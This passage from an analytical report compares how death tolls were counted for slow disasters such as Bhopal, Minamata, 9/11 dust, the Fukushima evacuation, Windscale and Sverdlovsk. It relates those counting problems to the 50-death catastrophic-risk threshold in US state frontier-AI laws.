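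His average is correct, but it is low because most of the recipients had minor injuries. Once the tribunals had doubled their awards, families with a recognised death had received about 206,000 rupees, or 89 percent of the 233,000 assumed in 1989, although inflation had reduced the money's value by then. Families whose death claims became injury claims lost much more.

By December 2026 nobody had reopened the Bhopal settlement, and news organisations were still using different death tolls. *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice*, in The New Indian Express, reported at least 5,479 deaths. In March, Business Standard's *SC refuses to interfere in plea on mercury leak risk* had given "over 15,000". The Hindi report *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (पटेरिया, 2026) gave both the older official figure of 5,295 and the victims' groups' claim of more than 25,000.

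Survivors were demanding compensation for later generations and pensions for more than 500 widows who they said had been wrongly left out. A separate case about survivors' medical care was continuing in the Madhya Pradesh High Court, with the next hearing due on 29 January, according to Naidunia's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी* (2026). That case is unlikely to change the official death toll.

### Minamata disease

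A register that stays open will still undercount if its criteria are too strict. In Minamata, Japan, a chemical factory owned by Chisso released methylmercury into the sea, and people who ate local fish developed brain and nerve damage. Doctors reported the disease in 1956, and a second outbreak followed in Niigata. Japan still accepts applications for official certification as a patient.

Since 1977 the government's criteria have generally required a combination of symptoms, such as loss of feeling together with poor coordination or a narrowed field of vision, so someone whose only symptom is numbness in the hands and feet is usually not certified. Japan has certified about 3,000 people in all. When a 2009 law offered smaller payments to people who did not meet the criteria, about 65,000 applied before the July 2012 deadline. Some of them may not have had mercury poisoning, but the criteria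 clearly excluded many people with symptoms.

Chie Mizoguchi's claim took 39 years to settle. She applied for certification in 1974 and died in 1977. The local government rejected her application in 1995. Her son went to court, and in 2013 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that she had had Minamata disease, even though loss of feeling was her only recognised symptom. She entered the official count 36 years after her death. The government kept its certification criteria despite the ruling.

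People can go without compensation even while a register is open, if they miss a separate deadline. In March 2024 a court in Kumamoto accepted that some plaintiffs had Minamata disease, but rejected their claims because they had sued too late.

The number of certified patients isn't a death toll either. Most have died since the 1950s, but certification establishes only that they had the disease, not that it killed them. Counting every certified patient who has died would include deaths from other causes and leave out people who died without applying or whose applications failed.

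### World Trade Center dust

In New York, two official bodies keep different records of the people harmed by dust from the World Trade Center, which collapsed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The city's medical examiner decides who is on the list of people killed in the attacks, which has 2,753 names. Only three of them died later from illnesses linked to the dust. The first was Felicia Dunn-Jones, a lawyer who was caught in the dust cloud as she fled and died five months later. The medical examiner added her to the list in 2007.

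The World Trade Center Health Program, a federal programme that treats responders and survivors, uses a looser standard. Its doctors ask whether exposure was substantially likely to be a significant factor in causing, contributing to or aggravating an illness, so they can accept a cancer that might also have had another cause. Several thousand of the programme's members have died, but this total includes deaths from all causes and doesn't show how many people the dust killed. The Fire Department counts only the deaths it attributes to illnesses from the site. By September 2023 that count had reached 343, the same number it lost on the day of the attacks.

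Doctors can disagree about the cause of a death even when they can examine the body. James Zadroga, a police officer who had worked at the World Trade Center site, died in 2006. A pathologist in New Jersey attributed his death to the dust, but New York's chief medical examiner concluded that the particles in his lungs had come from something else and refused to add him to the list of victims. Congress later named the law that created the World Trade Center health programme after him.

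A federal compensation fund for people harmed by the September 11 attacks will accept claims until October 2090, though claimants must also meet earlier registration deadlines. A firefighter who develops cancer in 2040 may still be able to claim. The Bhopal register, by contrast, closed about thirteen years after the leak.

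## Deaths caused by the Fukushima evacuation

Japan keeps an official list of disaster deaths, and families can still apply to have relatives added. It includes 2,350 people from Fukushima Prefecture who survived the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of March 2011 but later died of injuries or of illness brought on by conditions such as life in evacuation. The accident could contribute to their deaths even if radiation never reached them, because moving frail patients is dangerous, and so is losing a regular doctor or living for years in temporary housing. When a whole region has to evacuate at once, the response can kill more people than the original hazard.

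### Hospitals and nursing homes in March 2011

On 11 March 2011 the tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions tore open reactor buildings over the following days. On 12 March the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, and later evacuated some contaminated places further out. According to Fukushima Prefecture's progress report of July 2026, the number of evacuees peaked at 164,865 in May 2012, and 22,625 people were still displaced in May 2026.

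Hospitals near the plant had no plan for a radiation release this large and had to move all their patients, many of them bedridden. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the evacuation and 17 more died within three months. Some hospitals in the stay-indoors zone tried to remain open but ran short of staff and supplies and had to evacuate in a hurry.

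Nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma, also in that zone, had a similar experience. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) found that the homes moved out every resident, however ill, because food, fuel and medicine were running out and people feared radiation. Three of the homes travelled about 300 kilometres without government help, to places that had not prepared for them. The residents had only simple floor mattresses, and their medical supplies stopped for three days. In a 2006 survey, 54 of the prefecture's 59 municipalities had reported having an evacuation strategy for elderly people.

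Other evacuees died more slowly. Yamamoto, Sawano and colleagues (2025), in *Necessity of long-term support after disasters*, describe evacuees who lost their family doctors, missed cancer screening or started treatment late. Many moved several times, and each move made chronic illness harder to manage. Isolation may have contributed too. *Factors Hindering Social Participation among Older Residents from Evacuation Zones* reports that 53 percent of older evacuees surveyed within a year of the disaster took no part in recreational or community activities. Without a comparable figure from before the disaster, we can't tell how much the evacuation changed participation. Tanaka (2015) suggests that the stress of long displacement and an uncertain future may itself have caused deaths.

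The causes of death also changed over time. Heart, circulatory and lung diseases were common, but Matsumoto and colleagues report that people who needed little nursing care tended to die later and of cancer. Most of these deaths probably came too soon for radiation to have caused the cancers, so late diagnosis or interrupted treatment is a more plausible explanation.

### How a family gets a death certified

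Japan calls these disaster-related deaths. The category dates from the 1995 Kobe earthquake, and its legal basis is a 1973 law on condolence payments. A bereaved family applies to its municipality and receives money if a committee decides that the disaster caused the death. In 2019 the Cabinet Office sent prefectures a national definition, which covers deaths from injuries that worsened or from illness due to the physical burden of life in evacuation. The death need not be immediate, but the disaster must be a close enough cause in law.

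The definition leaves a lot to the committee's judgment. Tomomi Miyamoto, a legal scholar who has served on Iwate Prefecture's review board since November 2011, considers the lack of a national standard the hardest part of the work. This mattered less when the law was new, because the payment was a gesture of sympathy from the municipality, limited to 500,000 yen for a breadwinner. Parliament later added the purpose of helping survivors rebuild their lives, so a family that a strict committee turns down loses practical support as well as recognition.

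Many committees used the Nagaoka standard, which dates from a 2004 earthquake in Niigata Prefecture, as a model. Under this standard, a death more than six months after the disaster is presumed to be unrelated. The standard also excludes some earlier deaths, including those of people who were not at high risk before the earthquake.

Minamisoma found this unsuitable for people who could not go home for years, so it wrote its own standard with no time limit. Yamamoto and colleagues summarise the city's test as whether the disaster "even slightly hastened the time of death". For a common illness such as pneumonia or heart failure, the committee asks whether the illness would have followed the same course without the disaster. The written standard requires a link between the disaster and the illness, and another between the illness and the death. Committee members look for these links in the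 family's statement, medical certificates and treatment records.

Suppose a woman with heart failure would have lived until 2014, but repeated moves weakened her and she died in 2012. Under the Nagaoka standard, her death would be presumed unrelated to the disaster. Minamisoma's committee could accept it as related, using a test similar to the CDC's for hurricane deaths.

The looser test probably includes some people who would have died at the same time anyway, since it is hard to rule out a slight effect on an 85-year-old with a weak heart. Matsumoto and colleagues also know of committees that certified deaths without any medical evaluation. But they suspect the total is too low, because a committee considers only the deaths that families bring to it. The forms are complicated, and many people don't know which deaths qualify. As at Bhopal, a person with no surviving family may never be counted.

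The six-month limit would make a large difference in Fukushima. Japan's Reconstruction Agency (2026) sorts the certified deaths by date of death. The table shows totals based on its figures for the three prefectures with the most deaths.

| Prefecture | Died within six months | Died later | Total certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 401 | 71 | 472 |
| Miyagi | 877 | 55 | 932 |
| Fukushima | 1,043 | 1,307 | 2,350 |

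More than half of Fukushima's certified deaths occurred more than six months after the disaster, compared with 6 percent of Miyagi's. More people in Fukushima may have died late because they were displaced for longer. Committees in Miyagi may also have rejected applications for late deaths, or families there may not have applied. The table alone can't show how much each factor contributed, because it includes only certified deaths.

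But Minamisoma's generous standard can't explain the whole difference. Only 37.8 percent of the city's certified deaths came after six months, so the share in the rest of the prefecture must be about 60 percent. Other committees may have been just as generous, but the towns nearest the plant had to evacuate completely and for longer, so one would expect more late deaths there.

### Fourteen years of additions

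The official toll was still rising at the end of 2025.

| Date of count | Certified deaths in Fukushima Prefecture |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 2,026 |
| March 2021 | 2,320 |
| March 2023 | 2,337 |
| December 2023 | 2,343 |
| December 2024 | 2,348 |
| December 2025 | 2,350 |

The first figure is from Fukushima Prefecture's five-year report and the second from its ten-year report. The others are from the Reconstruction Agency's counts of 2024, 2025 and 2026, which list the change since the previous count.

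Much of the growth came from slow certification. The current list includes 2,210 people who died in the first five years, but the prefecture had certified only 2,026 deaths by the end of that period, so the official count was missing at least 180 people who had already died. Committees added two people in 2025. One had died between September 2011 and March 2012, and the other about ten years later.

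The figure of 2,350 covers the whole disaster, including the earthquake and tsunami, but most of these deaths probably resulted from the nuclear accident. The seven municipalities that still contain land closed because of contamination account for 1,799 of the certified deaths, while Koriyama, a much larger city further inland, accounts for 10. But Minamisoma, which had 522 certified deaths, also lost 636 people directly in the disaster, according to the city's figures. Some of its certified deaths would have happened after the tsunami even without the nuclear accident.

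### Death rates in the nursing homes

Researchers can avoid relying on families and committees by comparing death rates before and after the evacuation. Nomura and colleagues did this with records from five of Minamisoma's eight nursing homes, covering 715 people admitted in the five years before the disaster. Of the 328 residents in the homes on the day of the earthquake, 75 had died by the end of the study, around the end of 2011 for most homes.

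Before the disaster, about 15 residents died for every 100 person-years, meaning 100 people living in the homes for one year. Afterwards the rate was about 40. That makes the relative risk 2.68, with a 95 percent range of 2.04 to 3.49. At the old rate one would have expected 28 deaths, so the excess is:

75 − 28 = 47 deaths

Applying the range for the relative risk gives 38 to 54 excess deaths. The estimate doesn't establish whether more than 50 people died because of the disaster, even for five buildings with complete lists of residents.

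The increase varied widely from home to home.

| Home | Residents on 11 March | Deaths afterwards | Relative risk (95% range) | Moves per resident | Length of first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 23 | 3.78 (2.22–6.26) | 2.9 | 306 km |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 3.01 (1.41–6.04) | 2.6 | 303 km |
| 3 | 50 | 9 | 1.63 (0.70–3.38) | 3.1 | 325 km |
| 4 | 69 | 25 | 3.93 (2.36–6.57) | 1.7 | 203 km |
| 5 | 87 | 6 | 0.98 (0.34–2.29) | 1.0 | 242 km |

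Long journeys don't explain the pattern. Home 3 moved its residents furthest and most often, yet its increase in mortality was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for age, sex and care needs, Nomura and colleagues found no effect of distance. The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones, but that may be partly because the frailest residents died early, leaving stronger people to move again.

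Homes 4 and 5 are the most puzzling pair. Both had suitable vehicles, government support and decent care on arrival, but the death rate nearly quadrupled at home 4 and didn't change at home 5. The head of home 4 thought the journey had been harder on its residents, who were often in and out of hospital. Frailty alone is a weak explanation, because the two homes had similar death rates before the disaster, about 14 and 16 per 100 person-years. Continuous medical care may have mattered more, since home 5 was a rehabilitation facility with its own medical service. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because there were only six deaths at home 5.

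The study had no comparison group that stayed, so its relative risk includes the effects of the shock of the earthquake and the loss of supplies. A later study by the same group, *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (2016), compared residents who left with those who stayed. Among 1,215 people followed until 2013, the risk of death was 3.37 times as high for evacuees, with a range of 1.66 to 6.81, according to *Public health after a nuclear disaster*. This is better evidence that evacuation caused much of the harm, although homes that evacuated may have faced worse conditions before they left.

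### Life lost to evacuation and life saved from radiation

The evacuation spared people some radiation, so its deaths must be weighed against the cancers it prevented. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than...*, did this for 191 residents and 184 staff of three of the Minamisoma homes. They measured days of life lost because a count of deaths would treat an old resident who died within weeks of evacuation the same as a young nurse who might die from radiation decades later.

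Researchers estimated the harm from evacuation by comparing survival before the disaster with survival in the 90 days after it. About 21 percent of residents in Minamisoma died in those 90 days, compared with 2 or 3 percent in an ordinary period of that length. Deaths also rose in homes in the neighbouring city of Soma, which did not evacuate, from 3 percent to about 8 percent. These rates imply roughly 36 extra deaths in Minamisoma, about a quarter of which would probably have happened without an evacuation.

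For radiation, the researchers compared the actual evacuation on 22 March with a later one on 20 June, by which time other facilities could have prepared. Staying until June would have exposed residents to another 0.4 millisieverts and staff to nearly 0.6. The researchers converted these doses into cancer deaths using risk models based on the atomic bomb survivors. They also estimated the effect of staying and receiving 20 or 100 millisieverts.

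| Cause | Days of life lost, all 375 people |
|---|---|
| Evacuation in March, including the shock of the disaster | 11,000 |
| Shock of the disaster alone, estimated from Soma | 880 |
| Radiation from staying until June | 27 |
| Radiation from staying, at 20 millisieverts | 1,100 |
| Radiation from staying, at 100 millisieverts | 5,800 |

Leaving in March therefore shortened lives by several hundred times as much as the radiation it avoided would have. If the harm from radiation keeps rising roughly in proportion to dose, staying would have become the worse choice only at a dose somewhere below 200 millisieverts. The staff, who were younger, accounted for 26 of the 27 days of life saved by leaving. For residents alone, the loss from radiation would have been only 530 days even at 100 millisieverts.

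The estimate of 11,000 is probably too low for these homes. It comes to about ten months of lost life for each extra death, and many residents of a home where 15 percent die each year could expect to live longer than that. Murakami and colleagues chose their methods to avoid exaggerating the harm from evacuation. But the three homes they studied, numbers 1, 2 and 4, had the largest increases in deaths. They excluded the other two because of their location and type, but a study of all five would have found a smaller average loss. They also had no estimate of how many residents would have died in a slower evacuation, or while waiting for one with few supplies.

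A rough calculation for the whole prefecture points the same way. To prevent as many deaths as committees have certified, evacuation would have had to avert 2,350 cancer deaths. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, that many deaths would require a collective dose of 47,000 person-sieverts, or an average of 285 millisieverts for each of the 164,865 evacuees. Residents of the Minamisoma homes received about half a millisievert before they left. People closer to the plant could have received far more, but the average for all evacuees would have had to be hundreds of times the Minamisoma dose. This comparison leaves out the additional years of life that younger cancer patients would lose.

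### The prosecution of Tokyo Electric's executives

The criminal case against executives of Tokyo Electric, the plant's operator, used a much smaller death toll. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' review panel overruled them and court-appointed lawyers took over. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's (2025) summary, the indictment alleged that the explosions forced an evacuation whose long journeys and waits killed 43 people. It also alleged that one more patient died because the doctors had to leave the hospital, and that the explosions injured 13 people. It did not allege that radiation killed anyone.

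These 44 people came from a hospital and a nursing home, according to Newsday. Some of them are probably among the 43 patients whom Matsumoto and colleagues mention, but the two groups can't be identical because those 43 came from three hospitals. Prosecutors had to name each victim and be ready to prove the cause of death beyond reasonable doubt, so they had good reason to choose people who died quickly and whose deaths were well documented. The 44 deaths are a few short of the "more than 50" in the AI laws. Adding the injured brings the total to 57, but a law that counts only serious injuries might exclude some of them.

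The Tokyo District Court acquitted the executives in 2019 and the High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. One defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of the other two, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, final. The court was not convinced that they could have foreseen a tsunami high enough to flood the site. A 2008 calculation for the company had produced a height of 15.7 metres, but the court thought the earthquake forecast behind it was too weakly supported to show a realistic danger.

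The acquittals therefore provide little evidence about whether the accident caused the 44 deaths, because foresight was the main issue from the first trial onwards. Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the outcome but thought a different charge might have been possible. He thought Tokyo Electric had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government, but the company reported it only four days before the tsunami. If the company had reported it promptly, he suggested, the government might have had the reactors shut down in time. Ruiko Muto, who led the group that had pressed for a trial, called the ruling "cold blooded".

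### Does an over-cautious evacuation count?

The published counts for Fukushima differ mainly in who is eligible and what proof is required.

| Figure | What it counts | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deaths attributed to radiation in the indictment | 2011 |
| 44 | People whose deaths the indictment attributes to the evacuation | 2011 |
| 47 | Excess deaths in five nursing homes | About the end of 2011 |
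| 60 | Patients from three hospitals who died after evacuation | Three months |
| 1,043 | Certified deaths, with a six-month limit | September 2011 |
| 2,350 | All certified deaths in the prefecture | December 2025 |

The smaller groups overlap with the larger ones, so they can't be added together. Cancer deaths projected from radiation dose would be a separate total, and Gale expects few, if any. If he is right, the Fukushima accident killed almost nobody or more than 2,000 people, depending on whether one counts evacuation deaths.

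The main argument for leaving evacuation deaths out of the toll is that somebody chose to evacuate. Matsumoto and colleagues write that "an excessive response to the nuclear event led to many disaster-related deaths". The Minamisoma homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, and the doses there turned out to be tiny, so one could reasonably say that their residents died because of fear and poor planning. Attributing their deaths to the reactor might also encourage the next government to evacuate too readily, because people would read 2,350 as a measure of how dangerous radiation is.

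But hospitals and homes often had less choice than this suggests. They were running out of staff, food and medicine, partly because the accident had emptied the area around them. Nobody knew whether the reactors would get worse. Matsumoto and colleagues include modelling by Shogo Takahara in which a release like the one from the plant's second reactor could expose people within 30 kilometres to more than 100 millisieverts. Two days indoors would cut the dose over the first week by more than half, so staying put might still have been better. Murakami and colleagues say explicitly that they do not blame the homes for leaving.

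It also seems wrong to make the toll depend on whether the evacuation was wise. If the wind had carried much more radiation to Minamisoma, the same residents would have died on the same journeys, but the decision to leave would have looked correct. It would be odd to attribute their deaths to the accident only in that case, since the accident set off the real evacuation too.

Counting these deaths doesn't put all the blame for them on the operator. The residents would not have died when they did without the accident, which is the usual test for causation, but most would probably also have lived longer if somebody had prepared beds, medicine and transport. A death toll has to count each of them once, even if a court or an inquiry divides the responsibility between the company, the government and the homes. Publishing evacuation deaths separately from radiation deaths would show readers what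 killed people and keep them from mistaking the total for a measure of radiation's effects.

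## Tolls revised after secrecy ended

Most of the tolls described so far differ because people counted differently. A toll can also change when people learn more about the accident itself, including what escaped, how much, and who was exposed. Governments sometimes keep that information secret, but in two Cold War accidents, its release changed the toll less than one might expect. After a reactor fire at Windscale in England in 1957, the projected toll rose from about 20 deaths to more than 100, mostly for reasons that had little to do with secret files. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, investigators overturned the official cause but found almost the same number of deaths, 66 instead of 64.

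### The first projection for Windscale

The Windscale reactor, which made plutonium for British nuclear weapons, caught fire on 10 October 1957 and released radioactive iodine, caesium and polonium for about a day. According to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024), officials banned local milk along about 20 kilometres of coast for roughly six weeks and had some three million litres poured down drains. Children nearby typically received thyroid doses of a few tens of milligrays, and the highest measured dose was 160 milligrays.

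The government quickly published a report on the Windscale fire but withheld a more technical one that it considered "not in [the] national interest to publish", according to *Revisiting the 1957 Windscale Nuclear Accident using Atmospheric Reanalysis data*, from ICHEC, Ireland's national computing centre. The technical report came out in 1988.

By then the National Radiological Protection Board, Britain's official adviser on radiation, had projected a toll. According to The Press' *Cancer link to reactor accident* (1983), its November 1982 report estimated up to 260 thyroid cancers, 13 of them fatal, and another seven deaths from other cancers or hereditary disease, which makes 20 deaths in all.

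Ministers stressed that nobody had observed any of these cases. In Hansard (1983), the record of the British parliament, the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, called the estimates "statistical probabilities" and an upper limit. Hansard also records the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replying in April that there was no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had died because of the release. Her answer was accurate as a count of identified deaths, but it would have been equally accurate if the fire had caused 100 cancer deaths.

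### Polonium and new risk factors

The board had left polonium out of its first projection, although the government had not kept it secret. In March 1983 the energy minister John Moore pointed out in Hansard that two measurements of polonium in the air, one British and one Dutch, had been public since 1958. He said the average dose from the polonium was about the same as one week of natural background radiation, and that including it would not significantly change the doses of people living closest to the plant.

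A week of background radiation sounds negligible, but, as with Chernobyl's fallout across Europe, the doses add up. The board's later information sheet, *Radiological Consequences of the 1957 Windscale Fire*, puts the British average at about 2 millisieverts a year, or 0.038 a week. If Moore's average applied to the whole population of about 50 million, the collective dose was:

0.038 millisieverts × 50 million people ≈ 1,900 person-sieverts

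Polonium would add 19 deaths, nearly doubling the board's total, at the 1 percent risk per sievert that experts still used for Chernobyl in 1986. It would add 96 deaths at the later figure of 5 percent.

The board published an addendum in September 1983. When an MP asked in 1986 how many people were expected to die, the environment minister William Waldegrave gave no number and referred him to the two reports (Hansard, 1986). Around 1990 the board's director updated the projections because international estimates of cancer risk had risen. A widely quoted estimate of 100 fatal and 90 non-fatal cancers probably comes from these updates.

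The estimated number of deaths rose about fivefold even though the estimated number of thyroid cancers fell. McNally and colleagues cite a tentative estimate by the director of about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe from a collective thyroid dose of 26,000 person-grays, which is a risk of 0.23 percent per gray. With the same dose, the earlier estimate of 260 cases would imply 1 percent per gray. If 5 percent of thyroid cancers are fatal, as the board assumed in 1982, 60 cases would cause three deaths, so other cancers must account for nearly all of the 100.

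Polonium probably explains more of the increase than the new risk factors do on their own. If the risk per sievert is five times as high, the original seven deaths from other causes become 35. Adding three thyroid deaths gives 38, which leaves about 60 for polonium. This split is rough, partly because the seven included hereditary disease, but it suggests that a projection without polonium would have stayed below 50. The board's "upper limit" of February 1983 applied only to the substances it had included.

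The government's release of its papers seems to have contributed little to the revised toll. ICHEC describes the 1988 report as having much more technical detail on the fire but none on how the fallout spread, which a better estimate would have required. In Hansard's *Windscale fire*, an MP asked after the release whether the government would review its earlier denials. The health minister, Edwina Currie, replied that it had already had all the relevant health information in April 1983. This fits ICHEC's description, though it could also be read as an admission that ministers had known more than they said.

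### A larger release

New weather analysis did help show where the fallout spread. The reactor's own instruments recorded little that was useful, so Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, estimated the releases from contamination measured outside the reactor and a reconstruction of the winds. They found that the plume had travelled further east than earlier researchers thought, so more radioactive material must have escaped. They could estimate the main releases only to within a factor of about two.

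John Garland said the release was "roughly twice" the amount first estimated, according to Celtic Connection (2007). The projected number of cancers rose much less, from about 200 to about 240, as BBC News' *Windscale fallout underestimated* (2007) reported. The headline of Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) is therefore misleading.

Under the linear no-threshold model, doubling everybody's dose would have doubled the estimated number of cancers. The most likely reason the estimate didn't double is that earlier researchers had not relied only on the size of the release. They already knew roughly what the doses were where people had measured radioactivity in the air, in milk or in residents' thyroids, so a higher estimate of the release raises the estimated doses mainly in places without such measurements. "Initially assessed" may also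 refer to an older estimate than the one used to calculate the 200 cancers.

The table combines these projections. The number of deaths for 2007 is based on the assumption that the same share of cancers is fatal as in the estimate from around 1990.

| Projection | What changed | Cancers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | First projection, without polonium | 260 in the thyroid, others not given | 20 |
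| Around 1990 | Polonium and new risk factors | 190 | 100 |
| 2007 | Larger release, plume further east | 240 | About 125 |

The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* gives the 200 and the 240 as deaths, which roughly doubles the toll, though it acknowledges that nobody could confirm whether the true number was 200, 240, zero or 300. It puts cancer deaths in the United Kingdom at almost 153,500 in 2005. A total that size can vary by chance by about 780 either way, so 125 deaths spread over decades would be undetectable in the yearly totals.

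### Looking for the thyroid cancers

Researchers have a better chance of finding an effect among people who were young children near Windscale in 1957. McNally and colleagues traced 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of Cumbria, the county around the plant. They found five thyroid cancers between 1981 and 2020, fewer than the 7.4 expected at the rate in the rest of Cumbria. Only 643 of these people were born in the most contaminated area, and none appeared in the cancer registers.

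This is reassuring, but it hardly tests the projection, because the study could easily have missed a few extra cases. The rate in the contaminated areas was 0.68 times the rate elsewhere, with a 95 percent range of 0.24 to 1.56. The top of that range would mean about four extra cases. The director's estimate implied about eight in the affected parts of Cumbria, counting people of all ages over their whole lives. The study could not include cancers diagnosed before 1981 because the national registers were incomplete.

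Workers involved in the fire have not shown an effect either. *Mortality and cancer registration experience*, a 50-year follow-up, found that their cancer death rate was about 5.5 percent lower than that of colleagues who were not involved, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study had little power to detect a small increase.

### Tainted meat at Sverdlovsk

The Sverdlovsk outbreak left far better evidence of who had died, although the Soviet authorities tried harder to hide what had happened. In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) recounts that Soviet journals blamed contaminated meat and contact with sick animals, while American agencies believed that the bacteria had escaped from a military laboratory. In 1988, Soviet doctors visiting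 the United States reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating bad meat.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first doubted the American explanation. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, describes him as sceptical of intelligence that came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's eventual conclusion is more credible because he had no theory of a leak to defend when he asked to investigate.

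The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Abramova and Grinberg, still had notes on 42 autopsies in which they had diagnosed anthrax, and tissue specimens also survived. Meselson (1993) explained in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that their findings indicated the victims had breathed in the bacteria, which bad meat could not account for.

Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and asked families where the patients had been before they fell ill. The team could locate 66 patients, including some survivors, and found that 60 of the 66 had been in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Five of those 60 lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and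 rarely did so again that month. The team's work added no names to the toll, but it linked nearly all of the deaths to the laboratory and to that Monday.

### Rebuilding the list of victims

The team's main source for the names was a government list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that their families could receive compensation. The team had reason to distrust this list and so compared it with other evidence.

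| Source | Deaths found | Also on the government list |
|---|---|---|
| Graves in the sector set aside for anthrax victims | 66 | 61 (the other 5 had no legible name) |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 | 41 (the other was an unidentified man) |
| Hospital notes | 48 | 46 |

The team removed three people from the list because a new examination of their tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added the unidentified man:

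68 − 3 + 1 = 66 deaths

One can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people both of them missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If the lists are independent:

total ≈ (names on one list × names on the other) / names on both

For the government list and the hospital notes, this gives 68 × 48 / 46, or about 71. That agrees with the likely toll of "close to 70" given in *Englund article*, an email to an army colonel (Meselson, 1998). But the two lists probably aren't independent, since the KGB records behind the government list may have come from the same hospitals as the notes. If both lists missed the same people, the estimate will be too low.

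The interviews are a better check because relatives did not depend on files. The team spoke to families or friends of 43 people on the list, and nearly all the other victims they mentioned were also on it. At the army base, the team asked an officer's widow and the postmistress for names without showing them the list, and neither could add a name to it.

### The claim of 1,000 deaths

In February 1998 the Baltimore Sun reported a much higher estimate from Sergei Volkov, a former environmental official in the city. He had gone door to door and obtained a few records that the KGB had missed, and he believed the toll was closer to 1,000 than 100. He said many of the dead were soldiers from Central Asia who had been sent to clean up the district. According to Volkov, they died in a "second wave" that lasted until June, and the authorities cremated and buried them in numbered graves.

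Meselson rejected this in his email. He knew of no reliable evidence for a second wave, and the recorded cases declined steadily each week. He argued that if many more local people had died, their families would be complaining that they had not received the extra pension. His team had found only one such family, and the medical evidence suggested that their relative had died of something else.

His argument is strong for local residents. If 1,000 of them had died and the hospital notes covered a random selection of those deaths, only about three of the 48 deaths in the notes should have been on the government list, but 46 were. The argument is weaker for the soldiers, because their families lived far away and may never have known what they died of, and none of the sources in the table would necessarily include them. The team also held no interviews inside the laboratory's compound, where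 about 5,000 people lived, although five of its residents are on the list. A modest undercount is therefore possible, but a claim that hundreds of soldiers are missing from the count would need much better evidence than the newspaper offered.

The Sun also got the official toll wrong by counting cases as deaths, the same mistake a journalist made about Windscale. It reported that the Soviet government had raised the number of deaths to 92, but Meselson pointed out that the correct number was 96 and included 32 people who survived.

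Volkov also claimed that death rates in the affected district had remained higher than in the rest of the city for 19 years. The article gives no numbers for this excess mortality and doesn't address whether the district was already unhealthier before 1979. It also suggests, again without a number, that the live vaccine given to residents may have killed some people. About 47,000 people received the vaccine, so even a rare fatal reaction could noticeably raise a toll this small. The Fukushima evacuation raised the same question of whether to count deaths caused by the response to a disaster.

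The Soviet figure of 64 deaths at Sverdlovsk was already above 50, so a law with that threshold would have applied under either count if someone could prove the cause. Proving it took until the 1990s, far too long for any reporting deadline in the AI laws. The Windscale projection passed 50 only when the board's scientists changed the inputs, about three decades after the fire.

Of the 66 people in the Sverdlovsk toll, 65 are known by name, so a sceptic can dispute the toll person by person. Volkov could still turn out to be right if someone found a burial register for the soldiers. The Windscale toll can't be settled with a register because all of the projected deaths are statistical, and nobody can name the victims.

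## What the AI laws count

California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk from AI in almost the same words. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" in its summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition includes no rules for counting. Nobody would need them after a plane crash, and after many slower disasters the injuries or property damage would pass the threshold whatever the death toll. Counting rules matter most when radiation, poison or germs kill people slowly and cause few early injuries, and those are also the deaths people dispute for decades.

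### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition comes from California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) added it to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but many of the Illinois law's duties start a year later.

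All three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

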